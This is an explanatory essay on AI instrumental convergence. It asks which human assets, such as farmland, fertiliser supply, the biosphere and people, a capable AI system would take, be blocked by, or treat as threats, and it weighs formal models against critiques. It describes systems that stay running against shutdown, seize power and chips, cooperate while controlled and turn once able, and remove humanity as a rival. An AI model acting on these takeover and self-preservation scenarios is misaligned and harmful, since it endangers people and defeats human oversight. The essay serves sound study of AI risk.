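# Which resources AI systems would value, and which human assets they would neglect

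## What it means for an AI system to value a resource

Every AI system runs on chips, which need electricity and cooling, and the installation that houses them needs land, metals and concrete. Since at least 2008, researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have asked what would happen if a system pursued goals skillfully enough to seek these resources itself. It would need some things that people also need, such as power and land, but might have no use for other things people value, such as a cathedral. Knowing which assets such a system would value helps us judge whether people and AI systems would have much to fight over, and what people might lose even without a fight.

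In this debate, an AI system "wants" a resource if its plans include getting the resource and it would give up something else to do so. It need not have feelings or cravings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of tax returns. People fill them out to avoid trouble, and we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because achieving it helps to reach a final goal. Suppose a woman bakes at home because she loves eating fresh bread. Eating the bread is her final goal, or close to one, while buying an oven and earning the money for it are instrumental goals. If a good bakery opened next door, she might lose all interest in ovens and still love fresh bread just as much.

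In a thought experiment, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi indefinitely. The goal refers to nothing physical, but calculating digits takes chips and electricity, and those take mines, factories and power stations. The system would also have a reason to keep itself running, since it can't calculate when switched off. A system built to make paperclips would value much the same things. Bostrom calls this overlap instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals.

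### Derived demand

Economists have long had a similar idea. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall observed that bread satisfies people's wants directly, while a flour mill and an oven do so only by helping to make bread. The demand for the mill is a derived demand, meaning that people want the mill only for what they can make with it.

Marshall also worked out how much a buyer will pay for such an input. The limit is what the finished product sells for, less what all the other inputs cost. His illustration is a knife. If buyers will take *q* knives at a price of *D*(*q*) each, and blades for that many knives cost *B*(*q*) each, then the most that a cutler will offer for a handle is

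*h*(*q*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*(*q*).

The same rule applies to the pi system, with digits in place of money. Suppose a set of solar panels and chips would yield 100 units of digits on one hectare and 97 on the next-best site. The hectare is then worth 3 units to the system, regardless of its soil quality or the wheat it grows.

Derived demand can disappear quickly. A system that wants copper for its wiring stops wanting it when aluminium does the job at lower cost, so any list of what AI systems would want holds only for a given state of technology. Derived demand can also be very strong. Marshall noted that when an input makes up a small part of the total cost, its price can rise steeply before buyers cut back. Plasterers' wages, for example, could go up by half and the price of a house would hardly change. Land for data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, seems to behave in this way.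 *The US Data Center Boom Is Feeding on the Nation's Agricultural Crisis* (Truthout, 2026) reports that bids from data-centre developers have pushed the price of farmland in parts of Ohio from $8,000 to $150,000 an acre. At that price, land for the average campus of 224 acres costs about $34 million, which is small compared with the cost of the chips installed there. Developers can therefore pay nearly twenty times what farmers would, even though they have no use for the soil.

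### Four ways an asset can stand in a system's plans

A human asset, meaning anything that people own, use or care about, can stand in an AI system's plans in four ways.

- It is *wanted* if the system can use it, whole or as raw material. A working power station is the clearest case.
- It is *in the way* if the system has no use for it but does want something that it occupies or uses up, such as the ground under a house.
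- It is *a threat* if people could use it to stop the system, switch it off or change its goals.
- It is *ignored* if none of the system's plans turn on it either way.

These labels depend on how an asset relates to a goal in particular circumstances, so the same asset can have more than one label, and its labels can change. An AI system would want a power station for its current, but the station is also a threat for as long as its operators can cut the supply. Bostrom writes in a footnote that human beings might be threats and that they "certainly constitute physical resources". Being in the way is less serious than being a threat, because a system can sometimes build around an obstacle easily, whereas a danger to its whole plan gives it a reason to act wherever the danger is.

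### The wheat field

What happens to a wheat field could vary widely, even though an AI system would have no use for the wheat. Machines do not eat, so wheat looks like a clear example of an asset they would ignore.

A farm that AI systems have no interest in may stay as it is, with the farmer sowing and harvesting as before. People who find that lack of interest comforting presumably expect this outcome.

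Someone may also pave a field because they want flat, cleared ground near water and roads, which suits data centres as well as farming. The field is then lost to demand for its land rather than to neglect. Researchers writing in Truthout used satellite images to find that nearly one in five US data centres operating in late 2026 stand on land that people farmed or ranched in 2008. Construction compacts the soil and ends its use for crops, which is a real loss to a district but barely affects the national harvest. Breakthrough Journal's *Why Land Use Is the Dumbest Argument in the Data Center Fight* (2026) points out that American farm output has more than doubled since 1948 while the acreage under crops and pasture shrank by about a fifth. The argument is sound for construction at today's scale, but it offers no assurance about an AI system that had reason to keep building.

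Finally, the harvest could fail even if nobody touches the field. Wheat needs nitrogen every season, and factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, which also fuels power stations. Anyone who wants electricity badly enough therefore competes with wheat farmers for gas, even if they never think about wheat.

Something like this happened in 2026 because of a war, with no AI system involved. When Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, it cut off a large part of the world's trade in urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, along with Gulf gas that Asian factories needed to make their own. In *War with Iran disrupts fertilizer exports* (2026), from the radio station KBIA, a fertiliser broker said that producers in India, Pakistan and China were running short of gas and having to cut fertiliser output to supply other industries. Those industries were not trying to harm farming. Farmers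 in Kansas saw the price of urea jump by close to 30%. According to AsiaOne's *Iran war fertiliser squeeze could spell trouble for next year's grain harvests*, India booked a record volume at nearly twice what it had paid two months earlier, a price many other buyers could not afford. This was a squeeze rather than a collapse. Earlier harvests had left large stocks of grain, and by October the *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026), from the fertiliser non-profit IFDC, described fertiliser markets as showing some relief, though still fragile. The episode is a mild version of the mechanism, which governments and traders worked hard to counter.

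Wheat can grow for well over a century without fertiliser, but it yields much less. One plot on the Broadbalk field at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, has had neither manure nor fertiliser since 1843. A guide to the experiments, Rothamsted (1991), gives its yield as about 1.2 tonnes of wheat per hectare where wheat is grown every year, and 2.6 tonnes in rotation with other crops. The best plots on the same field passed 13 tonnes in 2014, according to Rothamsted's *Broadbalk mean long-term winter wheat grain yields*, but this exaggerates the gap because 2014 was a record year and followed a switch to a new variety. A modelling study, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, gives a better idea of the average loss. It simulated a worldwide loss of the industrial inputs farms rely on and found that yields eventually fell by 35% to 48% depending on the crop. Wheat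 was near the worst end of that range, and local losses reached 75% or more where farming is most industrialised.

Around half of humanity lives on that difference, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), which draws on estimates from 40% to 50%. Its update, *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026), uses 48% and assumes that this share has not changed since 2008. These numbers are rough, because nobody can separate the effect of fertiliser cleanly from that of better seed and irrigation, but the number of people would still be very large if the true share were well below 40%.

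Marshall describes an older case of the same dependence. English ironmakers once smelted with oak charcoal, and tanners used the bark of the same oaks to make leather. The tanners petitioned the government to keep foreign iron out because they feared that if English smelters stopped buying charcoal, landowners would stop growing oak and bark would become expensive. Meanwhile, the ironmakers' demand for wood was destroying many of England's forests. A wheat field similarly depends on gas, ammonia works, diesel, railways and a farmer who can make a living. To judge whether the field is safe, one has to ask what the AI system plans for each of these, as well as for the field.

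### Who decides what is valued

Arguments about AI and resources often conflate three situations that share little besides the hardware and differ in where the chain of derived demand ends.

Companies run today's AI systems, and they buy land and power because customers pay for what those systems do. The demand for these resources therefore comes from what people want. Directors choose the sites, local officials grant or refuse permission, and owners can decline to sell. *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land* (Jacobs) describes a Pennsylvania farmer who turned down $15 million and a Wisconsin farmer who turned down $80 million. When headlines describe AI devouring farmland, firms are the ones buying it. The headlines do show what large-scale computation physically requires. Much of that would stay the same whoever was in charge, though the need for a road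 that brings in human workers might not.

In a second kind of case, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps) buy and sell in an economy that people still run. An agent's owner sets the task and the budget, and the agent picks the means. It might rent computing power or bid for electricity without being told to. What it can get depends on market prices and on courts that enforce ownership. Its purchases still ultimately serve human wants as long as it does what its owner meant. The wheat farmer in such an economy still owns his field but may be outbid for gas.

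Safety researchers worry most about AI systems that people can no longer correct or turn off. The value such systems placed on a resource would ultimately depend on their own final goals. They would respect prices and property rights, including a farmer's refusal to sell, only as far as they found it useful.

A system's conduct in one situation is a poor guide to its conduct in another, even if its goal stays the same. Bostrom gives the example of a system whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. While people control the electricity, the system cooperates with them because that yields the most digits. Bostrom writes that if it later expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once, though its goal would not. One can accept this reasoning and still doubt that anyone will build a system so single-minded. But that doubt is about the system's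 final goal, and good behaviour in a market is little evidence of what that goal is.

### Land, food and sunlight

Farmland often comes up in arguments about what AI systems would leave for humanity. Farming takes up 44% of the world's habitable land, which excludes ice, desert and other barren ground. That is 48 million square kilometres, or about a third of all land, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). One third of the farmed area is cropland and two thirds is grazing land. The grazing figure is less certain because it is hard to tell how much open rangeland animals use. Livestock and their feed take up 80% of farmland, but meat, dairy and farmed fish provide only 17% of the world's calories.

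A human body needs about 100 watts, or roughly 2,065 kilocalories of food a day, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. Both power figures appear in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cover only the energy in the food people eat, not the far larger amount of sunlight that falls on the crops, nor any fuel, heating or transport.

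The same page gives Earth's share of the Sun's light as one part in 2.2 billion. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere of radius *d*, the distance to the Sun. Earth intercepts a disc of that light with radius *R*, so its share is π*R*² / 4π*d*², or (*R*/2*d*)². With *R* at 6,371 kilometres and *d* at 149.6 million kilometres, the result is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches the page's figure.

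Humanity needs very little energy but, with farming as it is now, an enormous amount of land. The world's farms deliver about 800 gigawatts of eaten food from 48 million square kilometres, or about 0.017 watts per square metre. Yudkowsky and Soares add that being easy to provide for does not by itself protect anyone. A household could keep the nearest anthill in surplus sugar for almost nothing, but hardly any household does.

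There are three main views on which resources AI systems would value. One is that a capable AI system would want almost everything, because energy and matter are useful for nearly any final goal, and whatever people own is made of them or sits on top of them. Another is that it would have no interest in most human assets, because it could use power, chips and sites but has no need for food, houses or paintings. The third is that prices and property would decide, with AI systems buying what is worth more to them than to its owners and leaving the rest.

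## The case that a capable AI would want almost everything

If nearly any goal takes matter and energy to pursue, a system whose goal had nothing to do with people would still take what they own or depend on, even without ill will toward them. It would do so whenever this helped its goal more than it hindered it.

### How the argument developed

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any goal-seeking system would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless its designers worked to counteract them. These include improving itself, keeping others from altering its goals, avoiding damage and acquiring resources. He later illustrated the drive to acquire resources with a chess robot, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and with money it could buy chess books and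 hire tutors, so a harmless goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep them from its rivals.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He therefore rejects the objection that a machine clever enough to rob a bank would also see that chess isn't worth it. The machine could have a great deal of that skill and still have no reason to replace chess with a wiser goal.

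Bostrom thinks a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every task) would want more than the computers it runs on, even if it had no use for the status that people often seek through wealth. The value of resources depends on what their owner can make from them, and with mature technology, matter and energy could become faster computers, backup copies or defences. Getting more would also take far less effort once the system could build a space probe that copies itself, since one successful launch would set off all the rest. Even a system that cared only about one small volume of space could use the resources of distant stars to guard that volume and to calculate how best to arrange it.

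In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied this to human beings. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage, in which he describes people as containing useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms", and as depending on many more. He concludes that humanity could quickly die out. In Yudkowsky's better-known version, the AI neither loves you nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". People who repeat the line tend to leave out its context, which the LessWrong Wiki gives in *Basic AI drives*. Someone who wanted to fill a galaxy with happy beings would need matter and energy just as much as someone who wanted paperclips. Gathering resources is therefore not a sign of hostility, since a benevolent system would do it too.

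In the companion pages to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would bother with Earth, even though the rest of the solar system holds much more, because it starts out here. Leaving Earth's matter alone would slow it down, and the longer it took, the fewer galaxies it could reach, because the universe is expanding.

Amadori and colleagues call this family of views the extinction doctrine, and their quotations show that insiders as well as outside critics of the AI industry have expressed such views. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that most goals could use resources that people are using now, and that an AI indifferent to us might wipe us out while pursuing its goal.

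### The argument in symbols

Omohundro's claim struck some readers as obvious and others as absurd. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build computers. Mark Waser, on the other side, argued that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tried to establish what the claim depends on. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral candidate at Berkeley and Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

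They divide the universe into *n* regions, each with a state *s*ᵢ. At every step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions are open to it only if it commits resources, and some produce new resources. Its goal is a function *U* that scores the final state of the universe region by region:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

The agent carries out a plan with the highest score among those its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there.

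Now take just two regions: *W*, a works where the agent pursues its goal, and *H*, where people live. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in *W* without taking anything from *H*. Let *v* be the best it can reach in *W* with what it extracts from *H*, after paying for the extraction. If the agent is indifferent to *H*, that region adds the same constant *c* to its total either way. Leaving *H* alone gives *u* + *c* and stripping it gives *v* + *c*, so the agent strips *H* whenever

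*v* > *u*.

The constant drops out, and with it everything that people in *H* have built or hope for.

A little concern for *H* changes less than one might expect. Let Δ be the gap, on the agent's own scoring, between the best and worst states that *H* could be in. If the agent takes from *H*, the lowest total it can end up with is *v* plus the score of the worst state. If it leaves *H* alone, the highest total it can hope for is *u* plus the score of the best state. Taking therefore still wins whenever

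*v* > *u* + Δ.

So concern can protect *H* only if it weighs at least as much with the agent as the resources do.

### Two regions of four bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy they call the Bit Universe, and a very small version of it is enough to show the mechanism. Each region is a row of four bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it for good and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It scores one point for every 1 in *W*. The two regions start like this:

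*W* = 0 0 0 0  *H* = 1 0 1 1

People live in *H* and like it as it is. If the agent keeps to *W*, its best plan is to burn two bits and use the energy to flip the other two, so *u* = 2. If it burns all four bits in *H*, it can flip every bit in *W*, so *v* = 4. No other plan scores 4, so it burns everything in *H*.

Now suppose the agent also gets *w* points for each 1 in *H*. The gap Δ is then 4*w*, so by the rule above, taking still wins if 4 > 2 + 4*w*, or *w* < 1/2. Checking every possible plan gives the same threshold and shows what happens beyond it.

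| Points for each 1 in *H* | What the best plan does to *H* | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| less than ½ | burns all four bits | 4 |
| between ½ and 1 | burns two bits and keeps two 1s | 3 + 2*w* |
| more than 1 | burns nothing and turns the 0 into a 1 | 1 + 4*w* |

In the bottom row, the agent values *H* more than its own works, but it still rewrites *H* as 1 1 1 1 instead of leaving it as its people had it. Leaving *H* untouched is among the best plans only if *w* is exactly 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from their larger version that an agent indifferent to a region uses it up, and that an agent that cares about the region rearranges it to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match preferences as complicated as ours.

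### What the proof assumes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems are easy to prove, so the assumptions are the most interesting part.

- The agent maximises. It never settles for a plan that is merely good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real system could do the calculation, and that a limited system might never find the plan that strips *H*.
- The agent can use more resources. If *W* had started out as 1 1 1 1, nothing from *H* could have raised its score. A weaker theorem covers such cases: if harvesting *H* costs nothing overall, then harvesting is among the best plans, but leaving *H* alone may be just as good.
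- The agent scores only how things end up. Breaking a law or a promise along the way costs it nothing unless this changes the final state.
- Taking pays for itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return more. If people resist, their resistance counts only as an extra cost.
- The agent can act everywhere at once. It never has to put off *H* because a richer region needs its attention.
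- The agent can predict how everyone else will respond. The model has no separate place for other agents that bargain, retaliate or make plans of their own.

The agent must also be strong enough to strip *H* of its resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a weaker system might do best by trading with people, as long as trade yields more than force.

Philosophers disagree about how much the result tells us about real systems. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the significance of a group of theorems that includes this one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built a formal framework and found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, though he thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence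 hypothesis had been proven* is more confident, and expects the result to hold in a wide range of toy models and to bear on reality. The theorem does establish that an AI's indifference to us offers no safety. Someone who argues that a powerful maximiser would leave us alone because it has no interest in us still has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking what we have.

### Life as fuel

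*But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Soares on the forum LessWrong, gives three reasons why an AI system that was truly indifferent to life would destroy it. The reasons differ in the role living things play in the system's plans.

A capable AI would want living things because the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth, holds energy. By burning it, the AI could do whatever it was already doing a bit faster. One objection is that people don't take cows apart for their materials. Soares replies that we can't yet assemble the parts into anything more useful to us than a cow.

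He also says that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that area, though he notes that he is recalling the figure from years earlier without checking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the same ratio, citing Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), a study of how fast microscopic self-copying robots could consume the living world. Freitas estimated that land holds about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre, with about 10⁷ joules of chemical energy in each kilogram. That makes about 10⁸ joules per square metre, compared with at most 10⁷ joules of visible sunlight over an eight-hour day.

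*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), a more recent census, provides a check. It estimated that life contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, with about 470 billion on land, 6 billion in the sea and the rest deep underground. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight, according to Freitas, so life on land amounts to about 2.0 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and 2.0 × 10²² joules. Earth's land area is about 140 million square kilometres, according to the blog Do the Math, which gives 1.5 × 10⁸ joules per square metre. For the whole planet, the total is 2.4 × 10²² joules over 510 million square kilometres, or 4.7 × 10⁷ joules per square metre.

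The answer also depends on how one counts sunlight. Freitas's 10⁷ joules a day is too low for this purpose because it leaves out invisible light. His earlier book, *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), gives 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts for the whole planet, or an average of 3.0 × 10⁷ joules per square metre per day. That is too high for a solar panel on the ground, because air and clouds block part of the light. The true ratios should lie between the two columns.

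| | Energy in living matter per square metre | Days of sunlight, visible light only | Days of sunlight, before losses in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 1.5 × 10⁸ J | 15 | 4.9 |
| Whole planet | 4.7 × 10⁷ J | 4.7 | 1.6 |

Soares remembered the ratio well, at least for land. For the whole planet, it is about a third as large, because the ocean covers 71% of the surface and holds very little living matter. Bar-On and colleagues put the uncertainty in their total at a factor of 1.7 either way, which could change these numbers a good deal but not the overall conclusion.

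However, burning every living thing on Earth would provide a one-time supply of energy equal to between 0.4% and 1.3% of what sunlight delivers every year. Most of it would come from plants, which hold about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things. Human bodies hold 0.06 billion tonnes, and burning them would release about as much energy as the Sun delivers to the planet in 15 seconds. Yudkowsky is right that people are made of usable atoms, but human bodies would hardly be worth collecting as fuel.

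An indifferent maximiser might still burn the forests, because in the model it harvests whatever yields more than the harvest uses up. Soares similarly says that the system needn't choose between the biosphere and the Sun, since it can have both. The extra energy would matter most to a system that had not yet built many solar panels and wanted to grow quickly. Heat limits the pace, though, because consuming the biosphere in a day or two would release heat about as fast as the planet receives it from the Sun. Freitas calculated that his robots would need about 20 months to consume it while warming the planet by only about 4°C.

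### The Sun, and a second AI

Soares argues that a system that wanted all the Sun's light might surround the Sun with collectors or take it apart, and Earth would then freeze. The system wouldn't need to harvest living things for this to happen. Farms, forests and people would be *in the way* because they use a tiny part of the light. Unlike the argument about fuel, this one involves enough energy to matter even to a very advanced system. But it applies only to a system that can build on the scale of a star and has a use for that much energy.

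Finally, people would be *a threat* because they could build another AI. Soares grants that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but people who had just built one could build a second, which might be a serious opponent. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the first AI than either protecting every installation against whatever people built next or watching everyone closely enough to stop them.

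In this argument, people are dangerous because of their ability to build advanced AI, which most of them don't have. Building a rival takes chip factories, data centres, large amounts of electricity and a fairly small number of people with the right skills. A system that had already seized the chips and power stations, which it would want anyway, would have removed most of the danger without doing anything to the other eight billion people. It would still have to stop people from rebuilding, and how hard that is depends on how far ahead it is.

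In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, finds it plausible that a weak AI system would kill most people in order to win a conflict with them. He thinks humanity would pose a negligible danger to a very powerful system, which could guard against it with a tiny share of its resources. Another commenter adds that assigning several superintelligent guards to each human need not take much energy compared with keeping that human alive. These replies seem right about a system that is already far ahead, but they are not very reassuring about the period before that, when a new system might have only weeks to act and good reason to fear the next laboratory's model.

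Christiano worries most about a fight between AI systems. If two of them are competing, a lead of a few days might win one a much larger share of everything, so neither could spare the time to be careful with people. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights because he thinks a single system would quickly gain a decisive lead. On either account, the danger to people depends heavily on how secure the leading system thinks it is, and the two-region model leaves this out.

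### Which steps need an open-ended goal

Some of this reasoning applies to any goal. A system asked to make a cup of tea needs water, a kettle and some electricity, and it has to stay switched on until the tea is ready. Convergence in this sense is nearly undeniable, but it implies demand only for what the task requires.

Getting from there to wanting almost everything requires an open-ended goal, meaning one for which more resources always allow a better result. Examples are calculating as many digits of pi as possible and making as many paperclips as possible. With such goals, *v* exceeds *u* for every region that yields more resources than harvesting it uses up, and the system never has enough.

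Bostrom argues that goals that look limited can also lead a system to keep acquiring resources. A system that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would make success slightly more certain, so a system that maximised its chance of success would keep acquiring resources for more checks. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes a similar claim about a superintelligence that wanted only to keep a single button pressed.

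This extension is much more fragile than the argument about pi. Bostrom notes that the benefit of each further test shrinks steeply, and that the system keeps testing only if it gives up nothing it values by doing so and has nothing better to do. A slight preference against waste would be enough to stop the testing. So would a design that stops at 99% certainty. This is roughly what the economist Herbert Simon meant by satisficing, which is accepting any plan that meets a set standard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are wary of relying on this, because a satisficing system could meet its standard by building a powerful maximiser and letting it do the work.

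The argument about a rival AI depends on the system having a long-term goal, though the goal can be small. A system that must protect one painting for a thousand years has reason to worry about what people might build in that time, but a system that will finish its job within a few days has little reason to care.

Even an open-ended goal leads to unlimited acquisition only under favourable conditions. Bostrom expects that systems without easy ways to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, will often find expansion not worth the investment. Equally powerful competitors may also already hold the resources a system wants. He says that nobody yet understands well how a superintelligence should act if it can't rule out the existence of others like itself.

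## The case that most human assets would be of no interest to it

A system with an open-ended goal has a use for any matter and energy it can reach, but people seldom value things for their matter and energy. A house, for example, is worth far more to its owner than its bricks are. An AI system might therefore neglect most of what we value, and some philosophers doubt that it would seek resources at all.

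### A system without a homeland

The philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems may see little use in controlling territory or physical resources, and that a conflict with them might instead be over access to crucial information or control of large parts of the internet. One argument for this is that states want territory because their people live on it, get food from it and pay taxes on what they earn there. A digital system has nobody to house or feed, and it can copy itself to any suitable machine, so losing one place does it little harm if it has another. It would therefore ignore most land and most of what is on it.

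This seems true of much territory, but Goldstein does not draw the conclusion himself. He offers the remark as one of seven reasons why people would find it hard to predict who would win such a war. Elsewhere he accepts that AI systems would reach their goals more easily with more resources, and notes that the data centres they run on may be in cities. A system with no interest in territory in general could still care a good deal about one industrial district and the power lines that feed it.

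### Two economies that drift apart

The LessWrong post *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) takes the idea further with the following argument.

1. A superintelligence would mostly want things that people have no use for. The post calls them "hyperwaffles", a joke word for something as baffling to us as cryptocurrency mining would be to a medieval peasant.
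2. Space holds far more than Earth does of anything that both sides want, such as metals and sunlight.
3. Fighting people for Earth's share would cost more than fetching the same things elsewhere.
4. So the system would move to orbit, the asteroids or the deep ocean. People would go back to farming, crafts and caring for one another, and their descendants might feel as if superintelligence had never happened.

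The third step is the most interesting because it doesn't depend on the system's preferences. A system that cared nothing for people would still leave them alone if taking their resources were harder than mining an asteroid.

One commenter objected that a system starting on Earth would find Earth's resources easier to reach. The post's author replied that the difference is not that large. Earth has only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass, so people need only make it slightly harder to take apart than the rest. The percentage is right but misleading, because nearly all the remaining mass is in the Sun, and most of the rest is in Jupiter and Saturn, which consist mainly of hydrogen and helium. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so it would be a large part of the supply for a system that wanted metal and silicon in bulk. Material would be easier to carry away from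 asteroids, though, because their gravity is weak.

The same commenter observed that refined tastes have not reduced people's demand for raw materials, since satisfying our higher values has taken vast amounts of farming and strip-mining. Another reader imagined a young superintelligence blocking out the Sun for a year, or ten, to get the computing power it needed to learn to do without Earth. The author largely conceded the point, saying that separation describes where things might settle and that getting there would be extremely dangerous. Separation would also fail if the system ran short of resources early on, if it couldn't replace something that only people held, or if its goal required using up what people value. The author also agreed that nobody should build a superintelligence on purpose. The argument therefore offers little reassurance about the early years, when the system would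 have the fewest alternatives to what people already own.

### An appetite that evolution did not supply

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen argues that the urge to acquire things comes from a biological need that AI systems lack. A living thing must keep taking in food and energy or it dies. Natural selection therefore favoured organisms that secured scarce resources and kept rivals away from them, which is where the human appetite for wealth and power comes from. Developers and customers, by contrast, keep the AI systems that are useful, which selects for eagerness to please. Heylighen says an AI system would simply stop if the electricity failed, because the data centre's staff and equipment maintain the supply and the system's decisions play no part in it. He concludes that we need not worry about AI systems wanting to dominate or exterminate us.

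This is a good reason not to picture AI systems as having the ambitions of primates. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on them having urges, since a system could seek electricity because its task required it.

Heylighen argues that no machine could work out the best means to a single fixed goal, because there are too many possible plans. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways, and the real world is far less orderly than chess. Any capable mind must therefore rely on many partly conflicting values to decide what deserves attention. Language models absorb such values by learning to predict human writing. He argues that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

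Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen's argument, because programs that aim only at winning have beaten the best human players for decades while examining a tiny fraction of possible games. He could fairly reply that shortcuts that work in chess don't carry over to the open world. But a system can determine that more electricity would help without finding the best possible plan. Mining companies can't compute the best possible plan either, and they still buy land. Heylighen's claim about absorbed values is stronger, although a system can predict what people find acceptable without acting on it.

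### From useful to sought

Bostrom infers that because resources would help with most goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Several philosophers think this inference is hasty.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his own ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and would probably fail. He then imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and argues roughly as follows.

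1. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, we should treat Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires.
2. Randomly drawn desires are as likely to favour one action over another as the other way round.
3. Some biases do appear when Sia has three or more options, or a series of choices, but none of them is a bias towards gathering resources.
4. So Sia's rationality gives us little reason to expect her to gather resources, and at best weak support for the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

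The second premise follows from a symmetry. Let *D*(*W*) measure how well Sia likes a possible world *W*, and let μ be the value we expect *D* to have before we know anything about her. For every set of desires *D*, there is another, 2μ − *D*, that reverses all her preferences, and Gallow's random draw makes the two equally likely. So a Sia who would seize a power station rather than leave it alone is as likely as one who would do the opposite.

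The biases in the third premise favour actions that leave less to chance, keep Sia's present desires intact, or lead to more choices later. As an example of the last bias, suppose Sia sees five prizes on five successive days and must take exactly one. The first has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so there is an 80% chance that she waits.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a desire for survival or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to five rounds. She has six plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably start by risking her life. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one of the other biases, arguing that a rational agent doesn't need to preserve its goals.

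Much depends on the first premise. A random draw covers desires about every detail of the world's history, including how Sia reaches an outcome. Gallow thinks this is realistic, since a system calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to dismantle humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which scores only final states, excludes such preferences. But developers do not choose goals at random. They might train a system to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but nobody would train one to calculate as few as possible. Gallow grants that training for a task probably makes a desire to do that task more likely, but he sets the point aside. His result therefore shows that little follows from intelligence alone, and leaves open what follows from the goals that people are likely to build into AI systems.

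Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more concerned with how far a system would go. In outline:

1. The argument for catastrophe requires that a wide range of agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.
2. It isn't enough that power would help with most goals, because agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the others. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.
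3. The theorem he examines, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, shows only that most ways of shuffling an agent's values favour keeping options open.
4. So neither the usual informal argument nor the theorem establishes what the argument for catastrophe needs.

In a small example of the theorem, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. It values the three states at 3, 2 and 1, in some order. The best state is in the room in four of the six possible orders, so most orders favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what other orders would favour. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the fact that someone could swap those two values doesn't make him likely to rob her.

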